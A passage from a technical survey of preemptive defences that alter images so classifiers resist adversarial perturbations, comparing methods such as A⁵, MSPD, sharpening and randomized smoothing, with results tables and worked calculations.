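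Moon and colleagues tested the definition by running their algorithm approximately in reverse to reconstruct the original, then attacking the reconstruction. They tried attack sizes from a quarter of the budget to all of it and kept the lowest accuracy. The table gives their AutoAttack results for classifiers trained on ordinary attacks. The grey-box attacker doesn't know about the defence.

| Dataset and budget | No defence | Grey-box, ball around the altered image | White-box, ball around the original |
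|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 51.68% | 81.70% | 86.72% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 71.21% | 83.56% | 79.48% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 27.52% | 47.14% | 56.24% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 3.0 | 27.58% | 43.32% | 37.49% |

In the two ℓ∞ rows, the better-informed attacker does worse and doesn't lower accuracy at all, since 86.72% and 56.24% are also the accuracies without any attack. Extra knowledge can't hurt an attacker, who is free to ignore it. The results differ because the attacker's ℓ∞ ball is centred on a different point.

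The ℓ∞ norm makes guessing especially hard because a single value outside the limit disqualifies the whole image. If each of the 3,072 values in an attacker's CIFAR-10 image independently had a 99.9% chance of being within the limit, only about 5% of the attacker's images would qualify. The ℓ2 norm is less strict because it limits the combined error, so a few large errors may not disqualify an image.

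The defender can also make the original harder to guess by starting its search from a random point within its budget. In an ℓ2 test on CIFAR-10, about 80% of the reconstructions then landed near the edge of the permitted ball, which left little room for an attack. Reconstruction worked well when the search started from the original instead.

Centring the ball on the original input favours the defender if the original stays hidden, because many attacks then fall outside the ball. But it favours the attacker if they can reconstruct the original, because the defence no longer matters.

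In practice, it is hard to see who would enforce a limit around the original, because Moon and colleagues' defender discards it and nobody can measure the distance afterwards. A user could keep the altered picture and compare the posted one with it. Someone who sees only the posted picture won't notice that one value differs from the original by slightly more than 8/255, although the definition counts this as a failed attack. For ℓ∞, the grey-box results are the better guide to how well the method protects.

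### Defences that act after the attack

Other defences alter the picture after the attack, just before classification. The defender then sees only the attacked picture, not the original. The defence is also a fixed program, so an attacker who knows it can run it on many candidate pictures and send one that still fools the classifier.

In robustification, the attacker acts after the defender but can't choose the picture the defender starts from. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on the camera or the user's software, which would take this advantage away from the defender.

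*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021) describes a defence that is almost the same as robustification, but is applied when the classifier receives the input. An extra layer in front of the classifier changes each input to increase the classifier's confidence in whatever class it already predicts. Moon and colleagues also steer the picture towards the predicted class, but they take the prediction from the clean picture. If an attack has already succeeded, the anti-adversary layer pushes the picture further into the wrong class.

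Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested this layer with an attack that needs only the predicted labels. The layer's developers had reported 79.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. Croce and colleagues measured 66.6%, the same as for the classifier without the layer. This makes sense because the layer reinforces predictions without changing them. It had probably made successful attacks harder to find but no less common.

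Croce and colleagues tested nine such defences in 2022, and none was significantly better than a good fixed classifier. The robust accuracy of one fell from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%, and four made an already robust classifier slightly worse. The defences also multiplied the time needed to classify a picture by a factor of 2 to 518. The server spends that extra time on every classification, whereas a defender robustifies each picture once. Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising, and their tests don't cover newer designs.

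### Attackers who know the defence

Papers use "white-box" in different ways. Unlike Moon and colleagues, Wang and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the classifier but doesn't know about the defence. They call an attacker who knows about the defence "adaptive". High accuracy under "white-box attack" may therefore be no evidence of robustness to attackers who know that the picture has been altered.

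Knowing about the defence does not help an attacker inside the certified ball if the certificate is valid. Even an attacker who worked out δ_D exactly and subtracted it would only recover the original input. If δ_D is smaller than ε_A, that input lies inside the certified ball, so the classifier gets it right.

But the certificate covers only changes of up to ε_A to the received picture. With ε_D = 32/255 and ε_A = 8/255, the original can lie well outside the certified ball. An attacker who removed the defensive perturbation and then added an attack of 8/255 could change the received picture by up to 40/255, five times the certified distance.

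Without a certificate, an attacker who knows the defence can sometimes find wrong answers that a less informed search would miss. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a filtering defence, therefore describes its results against attackers unaware of the defence as an upper bound on robustness.

Wang and colleagues measured how much a knowledgeable attacker could gain against uncertified robustification. They estimated the defensive perturbation from the altered picture, removed the estimate, and ran AutoAttack on the result. On CIFAR-10 with budgets of 8/255, accuracy under attack was 74.0% without any defence. Their own defence raised it to 86.3%, but removal reduced it to 76.2%, eliminating more than four fifths of the benefit. For a shortened version of Moon and colleagues' method, with two rounds of optimisation instead of 100, removal reduced accuracy from 80.5% to 73.6%, slightly below the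 undefended figure.

The removal step can change the received picture by up to 8/255, and the attack can then change it by another 8/255, so this result is less damaging to these defences than it looks. An attacker allowed a total of 16/255 would do better to skip removal and use PGD alone. In the earlier test with varying attack sizes, PGD at 16/255 reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 60.3%. Removal is useful mainly to an attacker who has to stay close to the original picture. Wang and colleagues don't report checking that their attacked pictures stayed within 8/255 of the original, so the test may overstate what that attacker could do.

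Removal also worked only with the exact model the defender had used. With a similar model, or with general image-cleaning methods, it distorted the pictures without cancelling the defence. Wang and colleagues consider access to the exact model unrealistic and suggest that defenders train a private one as a kind of secret key. That may work for a single careful user, but a model installed on millions of phones would be hard to keep secret. Their experiments use public models, though an attacker would still have to work out which model and settings the defender had chosen.

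A private model doesn't help with Moon and colleagues' method, because their defender computes the perturbation from the target classifier. Anyone who knows the classifier well enough to attack it directly already has the model needed to remove the perturbation. Liang and Pun's sharpening uses no model, so an attacker could try to undo it with a simple blur. Liang and Pun tested it only against attackers who didn't know the picture had been sharpened.

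## Computing defensive perturbations with certified bounds

To certify a defensive perturbation δ_D, a verifier must prove it safe; surviving simulated attacks isn't enough. Frosio and Kautz search for such a perturbation with A⁵ (Adversarial Augmentation Against Adversarial Attacks), which they present as the first certified preemptive defence. The simplest version of A⁵ changes the image to lower the worst-case cross-entropy E, which certified training lowers by changing the classifier's weights.

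### From a free vector to a certified picture

Gradient descent can push δ_D outside the defence budget. To prevent this, Frosio and Kautz compute δ_D from a vector z with one entry per pixel value, and let the entries of z be any real numbers:

$$\delta_{D,j} = 2\varepsilon_D\big(\sigma(z_j) - 0.5\big), \qquad \sigma(z_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_j}}.$$

The sigmoid σ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so each pixel value changes by less than ε_D. With ε_D = 32/255, an entry of 0 leaves the pixel value unchanged, an entry of 1 raises it by 14.8/255, and an entry of 5 raises it by 31.6/255. The curve is steepest at zero and almost flat far from it, so once a pixel's change is close to the limit, later steps barely move it.

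Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Compute δ_D from z and add it to the picture.
2. Use CROWN-IBP to bound the class scores over every attack smaller than ε_A^R, the attack size that the defender assumes.
3. Turn the bounds into margins and the margins into E.
4. Compute the gradient of E with respect to z, and change z to lower E.

For step 4, Frosio and Kautz use RMSProp, a form of gradient descent that scales each step by the recent size of the gradient.

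The two-pixel classifier from earlier is simple enough to do one round by hand. At (0.5, 0.5) its score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5 is 1. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.3 can lower the score by 2.1, so the worst-case margin m is −1.1 and E = log(1 + e^{1.1}) ≈ 1.39. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial z_j} = -\,\sigma(-m)\cdot w_j \cdot 2\varepsilon_D\,\sigma(z_j)\big(1-\sigma(z_j)\big).$$

With ε_D = 0.2 and z = (0, 0), the gradient is −0.75 × 3 × 0.1 = −0.225 for the first pixel and −0.300 for the second. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 10 moves z to (2.25, 3.00), which gives δ_D ≈ (0.162, 0.181). The worst-case margin rises to 0.11, and E falls to 0.64, which is below log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the new image is 0.3-robust. In a deep network, the margin is only a lower bound, and the search usually needs many rounds.

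Frosio and Kautz state the budget for any p-norm, but the sigmoid limits each pixel value separately, so it enforces the budget only for p = ∞. Another norm would need a different formula, such as one that shrinks the whole vector when its norm exceeds the budget. The verifier is less of an obstacle because linear relaxation handles other norms through the dual norm. Frosio and Kautz tested only p = ∞ and say they don't know how A⁵ works with other norms.

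The published equations also do not keep the altered values between 0 and 1. A defender who has to send an ordinary image file would need to clip the values to that range and then certify the clipped image.

### Five versions

The search described so far is version O, for "offline". The other four versions replace the search with a trained network, retrain the classifier, or alter a physical object instead of a picture of it.

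| Version | What the defender needs for each item | What the optimisation changes | When the defence runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | the picture and its true label | z, for one picture at a time | offline, many rounds per picture |
| R | the picture | the robustifier's weights | on the device, one pass per picture |
| RC | the picture | the weights of the robustifier and the classifier | on the device, one pass per picture |
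| P | the object's design and its class | the object's appearance | once, before anyone makes the object |
| PC | the object's design and its class | the object's appearance and the classifier's weights | once, before anyone makes the object |

Frosio and Kautz say that O has little practical use, because a camera has no access to the true label and the search is slow. They use it to study when robustification is possible. A defender could use the classifier's prediction instead of the label, but would still have to run the whole search for every picture.

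Version R moves the expensive part to training. A robustifier R takes a picture x and outputs z in a single pass. Training adjusts R's weights θ to lower the average worst-case cross-entropy over N labelled pictures:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} E\big(x + \delta_D(R_\theta(x))\big).$$

The classifier C does not change, so a manufacturer could add R to a camera's firmware without modifying the server. Wang and colleagues timed A⁵ at 0.01 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a data-centre graphics card.

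The robustifiers are tiny, with two convolutional layers and about 1,100 weights for handwritten digits, and three layers and about 112,000 weights for CIFAR-10. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of its input, so each value of z for a digit depends on only a 7 by 7 pixel patch of the 28 by 28 image. R therefore has to compute each value with local rules, without using the digit as a whole. This fits Frosio and Kautz's observation that its output mostly had stronger edges and contrast.

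After one pass of R, the device would still have to compute bounds for the finished picture to produce a certificate. That certificate would prove only that the classifier's answer is stable, because the device has no label to check the answer against. The certified errors for R and RC are the shares of labelled test pictures without a proof, so a user can't tell from them whether a new photograph has one.

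In RC, Frosio and Kautz train R with C fixed and then train the two networks together, because training both from scratch is often unstable. If the learning rate is too low, the networks stay close to where they started, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. With a good learning rate, results get slightly worse before they get much better. A drawback of RC is that the service has to replace its classifier.

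Versions P and PC are for a designer who controls the object itself, such as a road sign or a typeface. The designer adds a defensive change δ_w to the object's appearance w, and a simulated camera produces many random pictures of the result. The optimisation lowers the average E over these pictures, under the assumption that the attacker alters a picture after the camera takes it.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and clothing

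Frosio and Kautz started from a published CIFAR-10 classifier trained with CROWN-IBP. The table gives their 2023 results for attacks of 8/255 and a defence budget of 32/255. They assumed an attack of 4/255 during robustification. For the A⁵ versions, the first column gives the error on defensively altered but unattacked images.

| Method | Error without attack | Error under AutoAttack | Certified error |
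|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, published figures | 54.02% | not given | 66.94% |
| CROWN-IBP, measured by Frosio and Kautz | 54.60% | 66.34% | 67.11% |
| O | 45.68% | 49.51% | 49.74% |
| R | 50.91% | 57.26% | 57.75% |
| RC | 35.26% | 37.13% | 42.76% |

(The Frosio and Kautz conference slides print 57.95% for R, probably a typing error.)

For O and R, the last two columns nearly agree, so the verifier bounds the true error tightly. For RC, they differ by almost six points, so the true error could be anywhere between 37% and 43%.

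The 200 extra epochs of training that RC's classifier received don't alone explain its gain. When Frosio and Kautz fine-tuned the classifier without a defensive perturbation (ε_D = 0), its certified error rose to 73.65%.

Frosio and Kautz call the comparison with CROWN-IBP "partially unfair", because CROWN-IBP has no preemptive defence. CROWN-IBP protects any picture that reaches the classifier. A⁵ adds protection only for pictures that first pass through the defender's software, which in this comparison may change them by four times as much as the attacker can. The drop from 66.94% to 42.76% reflects the benefit of this extra access and doesn't show that A⁵ is a better way to train classifiers.

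The baseline is also old. According to De Palma, networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound are the unquestioned leaders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. One of these, SortNet, has a certified error of 59.61% with no preemptive defence, less than two points worse than R. RC's certified error is still much lower, but a fairer test would also apply A⁵ to networks of this kind.

The results on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, also suggest combining A⁵ with networks of ℓ∞-distance neurons, which can't amplify a change in the input. With attacks of 0.1 and a defence budget of 0.3, R reduced the certified error from 22.92% to 15.75%, and RC reduced it to 15.53%. An ℓ∞-distance network had a certified error of 20.77% without a preemptive defence. Frosio and Kautz propose the combination but didn't try it. It could need much less computation, because a network with a known Lipschitz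 constant needs only one ordinary run for a certificate, and the search for δ_D could simply raise the margin.

Certification substantially reduces accuracy. The large attack-trained classifier that Wang and colleagues used as a target, with no preemptive defence, gets 26.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures wrong under AutoAttack at 8/255, while RC gets 35.26% wrong even without an attack. The attack-trained classifier is far bigger and has no proofs, but it would be a better choice than any version of A⁵ in the table for someone who only needs resistance to known attacks.

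### Why the classifier has to be robust already

For handwritten digits, Frosio and Kautz trained five classifiers against attacks of different sizes, from 0 (ordinary training) to 0.4, and applied A⁵ to each. These are the certified errors when the attack, the assumed attack and the defence budget are all 0.3:

| Attack size in the classifier's first training | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
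| No preemptive defence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.98% | 7.68% |
| O | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.40% | 4.81% |
| R | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.99% | 2.88% |
| RC | 88.66% | 1.38% | 1.36% | 1.59% | 1.90% |

O and R can't certify any digit for the three classifiers on the left. Frosio and Kautz describe the valleys of these classifiers as too narrow to hold the attacker's ball, so moving a digit to the middle of a valley doesn't help. They add that the worst-case cross-entropy did fall for the ordinary classifier, but not enough for the true class to score highest in the worst case.

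Loose bounds are probably part of the problem too. Melis and colleagues cite Mao and colleagues, who found that interval bounds stay tight in networks trained on them but not in networks trained in other ways. In an ordinary network, the bounds can become so wide that no margin is positive, even for a robust picture.

They can also stall the search by making its gradient zero. The one-input network from the section on proofs gives class A the score ReLU(x + 1) and class B the score ReLU(x). If a verifier bounds the two scores separately for ε = 0.6, the resulting margin is −0.2 at every input from −0.4 upwards. Because the margin is constant there, its gradient is zero and A⁵ would never move, although all these inputs are 0.6-robust.

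AutoAttack helps to distinguish digits that are actually vulnerable from those the verifier merely fails to prove robust. On the ordinary classifier, with attacks of 0.3, it still fooled the network on every digit after O or R had used a defence budget of 0.4, so the digits really were vulnerable. With attacks of 0.1 and the same defence budget, R reduced the AutoAttack error from 89.0% to 75.7%, while the certified error stayed at 100%. R had evidently made some digits harder to attack, but the verifier couldn't prove any of them robust. In both cases, a search with better gradients might still find robust points.

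RC can repair a weak classifier because it changes the weights. At a defence budget of 0.3, its best results come from classifiers trained against attacks of 0.1 and 0.2, which were useless for O and R. Frosio and Kautz think these classifiers work best because they start with high ordinary accuracy and then adapt to R, but leave open what the best starting point is.

RC failed when it started from the ordinary classifier. Its error of 88.66% is almost exactly what a classifier gets by labelling every digit a 1, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones. RC collapsed in the same way with the classifier trained at 0.1 when the defence budget was 0.05 or 0.1. But in another set of runs, without random shifts and rotations of the training digits, these two settings gave certified errors of 12.41% and 8.15%. This suggests that the training procedure caused the collapse, not a limit on what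 the pair could learn. Frosio and Kautz say they didn't tune the learning rate for every entry.

Random shifts and rotations usually helped. In the column for 0.3, RC's certified error was 3.02% without them. Frosio and Kautz attribute the difference to overfitting, because without the shifts and rotations the error on the training digits kept falling while the error on other digits rose.

R beats O on these digits, which is odd because O is given the true label and can use any perturbation that R could produce. With a perfect search, O would never do worse than R. Robustification can therefore do better than the 3.40% in the table with that classifier. Frosio and Kautz speculate that misleading gradients hamper O's iterative search, while R learns something more regular because it has to use one rule for all pictures. On CIFAR-10, O beat R by eight points.

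### Checking the results against the budget limits

The triangle inequality provides a check on these numbers. If C stays the same and ε_D is no larger than ε_A, no misclassified picture can be robustified, so the certified error after O or R can't fall below C's original error on unaltered pictures.

Frosio and Kautz report 72 results for O and R on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a non-zero ε_D no larger than ε_A. None is below the original error. Of the 52 results with ε_D larger than ε_A, ten are below it, all from O. On CIFAR-10, for example, the classifier's original error is 54.60%, and O's best certified error is 59.58% at ε_D = 8/255, 55.25% at 16/255 and 49.74% at 32/255.

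No result violates the limit. This is expected because the limit is a theorem, but a violation would have revealed a mistake in the bounds or the budgets.

A larger budget is necessary to reduce the error below the original, but it isn't sufficient. R never achieves a lower error than the original, although it comes within 0.01 percentage points on MNIST (1.33% against 1.32%). To correct a misclassified picture, R would have to move it out of the class that C predicts and well into the correct one, using only local detail and no label.

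The limit also shows how much a perfect defence could have gained, which makes the equal-budget results easier to judge. In the table, each classifier's training attack matches the test attack, and the CIFAR-10 entries are the best results across the three assumed attack sizes.

| Dataset, with ε_D = ε_A | Certified error before | Lowest possible | O | R | Share of the possible gain, O / R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
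| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.41% | 0.92% | 1.92% | 2.54% | 78% / 64% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 9.98% | 1.41% | 3.40% | 1.99% | 77% / 93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 67.11% | 54.60% | 59.58% | 61.16% | 60% / 48% |

These shares are respectable. On CIFAR-10, most of the remaining error comes from the classifier, which misclassifies more than half of the unperturbed images.

RC's certified error can be lower than the original classifier's error because RC changes the classifier. One of the MNIST classifiers had an error of 2.58% on unaltered digits. After joint training with both budgets at 0.3, the pair's certified error was 1.90%. By the triangle inequality, an attacker could still restore any of the original digits, so the new classifier must be right about every original whose altered version has a certificate, and therefore about at least 98.1% of all the originals. Joint training must then have improved the classifier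 on unaltered digits too, so RC's gain can't come from the defensive perturbations alone.

### Printed characters

For P and PC, Frosio and Kautz used 62 printed characters. Their simulated camera slightly crops and rotates each character, distorts the perspective, adds noise and blur, and changes the colours. The attacker may then change each value in the picture by up to 0.1. The defence may change each value by up to 1, which is enough to turn black into white.

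| Method | Error without attack | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.89% | 100% |
| CROWN-IBP | 3.85% | 13.85% |
| P, new shapes only | 3.08% | 11.84% |
| PC, new shapes and retrained classifier | 0.73% | 4.20% |

Changing the shapes alone lowered certified error by only two points, even with this very large defence budget. Here a single δ_w has to work for every view of a character, whereas O can fit its perturbation to one image.

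PC did far better, but it differs from CROWN-IBP in training as well as in the shapes. According to Frosio and Kautz's supplement, the CROWN-IBP classifier got 2,500 batches of certified training, with attacks that grew to 0.2. PC then trained for 105,000 batches with attacks of 0.125, much closer to the test attack of 0.1. Training against needlessly strong attacks tends to reduce accuracy, and the baseline's 3.85% error without attack may be partly due to this. Frosio and Kautz don't report results for a classifier trained on PC's schedule with the original letters, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 13.85% to 4.20% is due to the new shapes.

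The certificates also apply only to the simulated pictures, not to the letters themselves. Each certificate covers every small change to one picture, but a new angle or a darker room produces a new picture that needs its own certificate. The 4.20% is an average over the camera conditions that Frosio and Kautz simulated. They didn't print and photograph the letters, or test attacks on the printed page.

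### Larger networks and later work

Training a robustifier means computing bounds for every training image in every epoch, so it takes about as much computation as certified training. Training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 took up to a day on a single graphics card. TinyImageNet took several days, and RC's loss was still falling after three days. Frosio and Kautz say scaling to large networks is still problematic.

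A faster verifier would solve only part of this problem, because O and R also need a classifier already trained for certification. Such classifiers are much less accurate than ordinary ones. The bounds are useless for the large networks that photo services would want to use.

Maragno and colleagues note that a point can be robust to changes in the input but not to changes in the model. Suppose a linear classifier gives a CIFAR-10 image a score of 0.3, with the decision threshold at zero. Lowering each of the 3,072 weights by just 0.0001 can reduce the score by up to 0.3. If a service retrains its classifier, the old certificates no longer apply, and every camera may need a new robustifier.

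There has been little certified work since 2023. Liang and Pun (2026), in *Efficient Preemptive Robustification with Image Sharpening*, name only two earlier studies of preemptive robustification, by Moon and colleagues and by Frosio and Kautz. Wang and colleagues list more preemptive defences, including some for face recognition and video generation, but don't identify any of the later ones as certified. They prove four lemmas about properties of their own method, such as how well a perturbation transfers between networks, but none guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same for inputs close to a particular picture.

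The most similar method with deterministic guarantees is the one Maragno and colleagues developed for counterfactual explanations. It also works for decision trees, which A⁵ can't handle because they have no useful gradient. However, its exact attacks would make it even harder than A⁵ to scale to photographs.

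## Robustification by simulated attacks, sharpening and smoothing

A robustified image has to withstand every perturbation within the attack budget, but proving this for large networks takes an impractical amount of computation. In most work on defensive perturbations, the defender therefore relies on a weaker check, either testing the image against known attacks or accepting a guarantee that holds with high probability for a version of the classifier that averages over noise.

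An early form of the idea involves no attacker. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) changed pixels to lower a classifier's loss on the correct class, whereas an attack usually raises it. They optimised a separate design for each class, both for patches that could be stuck on an object and for the surface textures of 3D models. A patch covering 5% of an ImageNet photograph raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points across 15 kinds of image corruption, none of which were used in the optimisation. They also printed patches and photographed four household objects with a phone. A standard classifier recognised a toy racing car in 22% of poses without its patch and in 83% with it. These results aren't evidence of ε-robustness, because the corruptions weren't chosen to exploit the classifier's weaknesses and the study tested no attacks.

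### Simulating the attacker

Moon and colleagues put an attacker inside the optimisation. Their algorithm has two nested loops:

1. Run the classifier on the clean picture and take its prediction as the label.
2. In the inner loop, start from a random point within ε_A of the current altered picture and take 20 PGD steps that raise the loss for that label.
3. In the outer loop, compute the gradient of the loss at the attacked picture and change the altered picture to lower that loss, staying within ε_D of the original.
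4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a hundred times.

The gradient in step 3 should account for how the attack changes when the picture moves. For p = ∞ this makes no difference, because each PGD step uses only the signs of the gradient. A tiny move of the picture almost never changes those signs, so the attacked picture moves by the same amount as the altered one. For p = 2, the exact gradient contains second derivatives divided by the length of the loss gradient. That length shrinks towards zero as the picture gets safer, so these terms can become very large. Moon and colleagues leave them out. When they compared the two gradients on one picture, only the approximate gradient led to a robust picture.

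For p = ∞, this algorithm is very close to version O of A⁵. Moon and colleagues keep the perturbation within its budget with a tanh curve and optimise with RMSProp. A⁵ uses the same optimiser and the same curve, since 2(σ(z) − 0.5) = tanh(z/2). Apart from where the label comes from, the main difference is how each method estimates the worst attack. If ℓ is the cross-entropy for the correct class and δ̂_A is the attack that PGD finds, then

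$$\ell(x+\delta_D+\hat{\delta}_A)\ \le\ \sup_{\|\delta_A\|_p<\varepsilon_A}\ell(x+\delta_D+\delta_A)\ \le\ E(x+\delta_D).$$

A⁵ lowers the right-hand side, and Moon and colleagues lower the left-hand side. The three quantities can differ widely in a deep network, but they are equal for a linear classifier with two classes, because there PGD finds the worst attack and the bound is exact.

With the defensive and attack perturbations both limited to ℓ∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the method raised an attack-trained classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.68% to 81.70% without changing the classifier. When the two limits are equal, accuracy under attack cannot exceed the classifier's ordinary accuracy, here 86.72%, so the method achieved 86% of the possible gain. Version O of A⁵ achieved about 60% of its possible gain under AutoAttack with the same limits, though on a different and much less accurate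 classifier.

The result depends on the attack used to measure it. Under 20-step PGD, the kind of attack the inner loop simulates, accuracy was 86.23%, half a point below the cap. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by five points. As with E, a largest loss below log 2 would rule out every successful attack, and Moon and colleagues report losses below this threshold for 99.3% of the correctly classified test pictures. Yet in each of their four CIFAR-10 settings, AutoAttack still fooled the network on between 3.5% and 8% of the robustified pictures that it had classified correctly, so the simulated attack must have missed the worst attack for some pictures.

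Moon and colleagues also trained classifiers for robustified images. Training moves each image towards a lower loss, attacks the moved image, and adjusts the weights to classify the result correctly. The original image can stay near a decision boundary as long as the moved one is safe. On ImageNet with budgets of ℓ∞ 4/255, this mainly improved accuracy on unattacked images, which rose from 56.24% to 61.01%. Accuracy under AutoAttack after robustification rose only from 47.14% to 48.24%.

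### Defending a picture for an unknown classifier

Someone who posts a photograph usually doesn't know which network will classify it, let alone have access to its gradients. Wang and colleagues designed their Minimal Sufficient Preemptive Defense (MSPD) for this case. It uses two of the defender's own networks, an accurate classifier that supplies a label and a small attack-trained surrogate that supplies gradients in place of the unknown target.

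MSPD then makes two passes. In the forward pass, it averages the surrogate's loss gradient over 20 noisy copies of the picture and moves the picture to lower the loss. In the backward pass, it computes a step that would raise the loss and moves the picture the opposite way. This takes 0.02 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 34 seconds for Moon and colleagues' algorithm on the same graphics card.

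With one step per pass, the two passes are nearly the same operation. The backward pass finds a harmful point x + u and reflects it to x − u, which is exactly where a forward step from x would have ended, because the ball of permitted changes is symmetric around x. Consistent with this, each pass alone gave 86.5% accuracy under PGD on one target. The two together gave 88.1%, and this gain may come simply from taking a second step. Wang and colleagues prove that forward passes lower the surrogate's loss more and that backward passes transfer better, but neither difference can exist with a single step from the same point.

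Wang and colleagues tested the defences on ten attack-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that MSPD had not used, with both budgets at ℓ∞ 8/255. The table gives the averages. The unadversarial method is their adaptation, which lowers the surrogate's loss over 100 rounds without simulating an attack.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 61.0% | none |
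| Unadversarial, adapted | 90.3% | 62.3% | 38 s |
| Moon and colleagues | 90.2% | 73.1% | 34 s |
| MSPD | 94.2% | 78.3% | 0.02 s |

MSPD's lead over Moon and colleagues' method seems to come mostly from the choice of networks. On WideResNet-94-16, the largest target, accuracy under PGD was 77.1% without a defence and 84.5% after a hundred rounds of Moon and colleagues' method. A single plain gradient step with MSPD's surrogate and labels gave 86.1%. The noise averaging and the second pass added two more percentage points.

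A surrogate helps if its gradients point in roughly the same direction as the target's. Let g_s and g_t be the two loss gradients at a picture, and θ the angle between them. A small step of −ηg_s changes the target's loss by about

$$-\eta\, g_s\cdot g_t = -\eta\,\|g_s\|_2\,\|g_t\|_2\cos\theta,$$

so a cosine near zero means almost no benefit. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine for several surrogates against one attack-trained target, a transformer called XCiT-L12.

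| Surrogate | How it was trained | Mean cosine | Target's accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | | 60.2% |
| ResNet-56 | ordinary training | 0.005 | 61.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ordinary training | 0.012 | 61.2% |
| PreActResNet-18 | against attacks | 0.490 | 78.7% |

Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.018, so the ordinary surrogates were useless as guides to this target. A bigger network is not necessarily a better guide. An attack-trained surrogate with 356 million weights had a cosine of 0.484, no better than PreActResNet-18 with 11 million. Wang and colleagues found no way to pick the best surrogate except to try several.

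The target also has to be fairly robust. When an ordinary ResNet-56 served as both surrogate and target, the gradients matched perfectly, but accuracy under PGD rose only from 2.5% to 4.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that too many attacks succeed against such networks for one defensive perturbation to block them all. That fits A⁵'s failure on weak classifiers, although a search of only two gradient steps could have missed robust points nearby.

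MSPD keeps the definition's defence budget but replaces two other parts. It considers eight known attacks instead of all attacks, and an average over several classifiers instead of one named classifier. Improving that average is useful to someone who posts pictures on many sites, but it doesn't make any particular picture ε-robust for any particular network.

### Why A⁵ didn't help another classifier

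A⁵ did not help in the same study, where accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.7% with it and 74.0% without it. This looks like a failure to transfer. A⁵ took only 0.01 seconds per picture, so Wang and colleagues must have run a trained robustifier and not a search. Their target, WideResNet-94-16, is far too large for A⁵'s bounds, so the robustifier had almost certainly been trained to protect a different network.

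Overfitting to one classifier is a plausible cause. When the adapted unadversarial method optimised pictures on a surrogate, the accuracy of the target, WideResNet-94-16, under AutoAttack rose to 77.1% after two rounds but was back at 74.0% after 100. A⁵'s robustifier trains for 100 epochs on a single classifier and could overfit in the same way. Another possible cause is that networks trained on certified bounds have gradients unlike those of attack-trained networks. Measuring the cosine between the two kinds of gradient would help to decide between these explanations.

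Results from one robustifier and one target are weak evidence about certified methods in general. Frosio and Kautz say they don't know whether robustification transfers to other classifiers, as attacks often do. A certificate can't transfer, but the MSPD results show that other classifiers can still benefit without one.

### Sharpening without a network

Liang and Pun sharpen the picture without using a surrogate. Their filter multiplies each value by eight and subtracts its eight neighbours in the same colour channel. The result, called the Laplacian response, is zero in flat areas and large at edges and in fine texture. The defender adds α times this response to the picture and clips the values to between 0 and 1. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.6 and everything around it is 0.5, its response is 8 × 0.6 − 8 × 0.5 = 0.8. With α = 0.1, the pixel rises to 0.68 and each of its neighbours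 falls to 0.49.

Liang and Pun justify sharpening with a correlation. They averaged the attack perturbations that they had computed on ten different networks and compared the average with the picture's Laplacian response. The cosine was about −0.2, whereas for a single network it stayed close to zero. The part of an attack that many networks share therefore tends to weaken edges and texture, which sharpening strengthens.

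They call this response an important component of the networks' shared vulnerability. A cosine of 0.2 is far above chance for photographs with 150,528 values, where random directions would give about 0.003. But the squared cosine is only 0.04, so the Laplacian response accounts for about 4% of the average perturbation's squared length, and sharpening doesn't address the other 96%.

Liang and Pun tested sharpening against transferred attacks, which are computed on one network and used against others. They computed attacks on ResNet-50 or a vision transformer, with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, and applied them to 17 other networks. Sharpening lowered the success rate by 12.7 points on average. For attacks that aim at a chosen wrong class, the rate fell from 10.7% to 4.1%. Sharpening still helped when the images were JPEG-compressed before the attack, and at α = 0.25 ordinary accuracy changed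 by only 1.5 points. Networks already trained to resist attacks gained less, with attack success falling from 12.1% to 10.3%.

This is a good result for a single filter that runs on any phone, but the method keeps little of Definition 2. It uses no label and no classifier, doesn't limit the p-norm of the defender's change, and is tested only against attackers who can't see the target's gradients. An attacker who has those gradients would probably still succeed against ordinary networks, since even MSPD with perfectly matched gradients barely helped ResNet-56.

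### Robustifying pictures for a smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing restores the definition's guarantee against all attacks, within a certified ℓ2 radius. The radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of noisy copies that get the same answer. For example, to certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, at least 97.7% of the noisy copies must get the same answer. A defender can increase p by moving the picture first.

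Moon and colleagues adapted their two loops to smoothed classifiers. A majority vote has no useful gradient, so they average the softmax probabilities over a few noisy copies and run the simulated attack against that average. After the search, they compute the certificate separately from 100,000 noisy copies. With ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 for both sides on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 55.58% to 77.95%. On ImageNet, with budgets of 3.0 and σ = 1, it rose from 12.68% to 27.89%.

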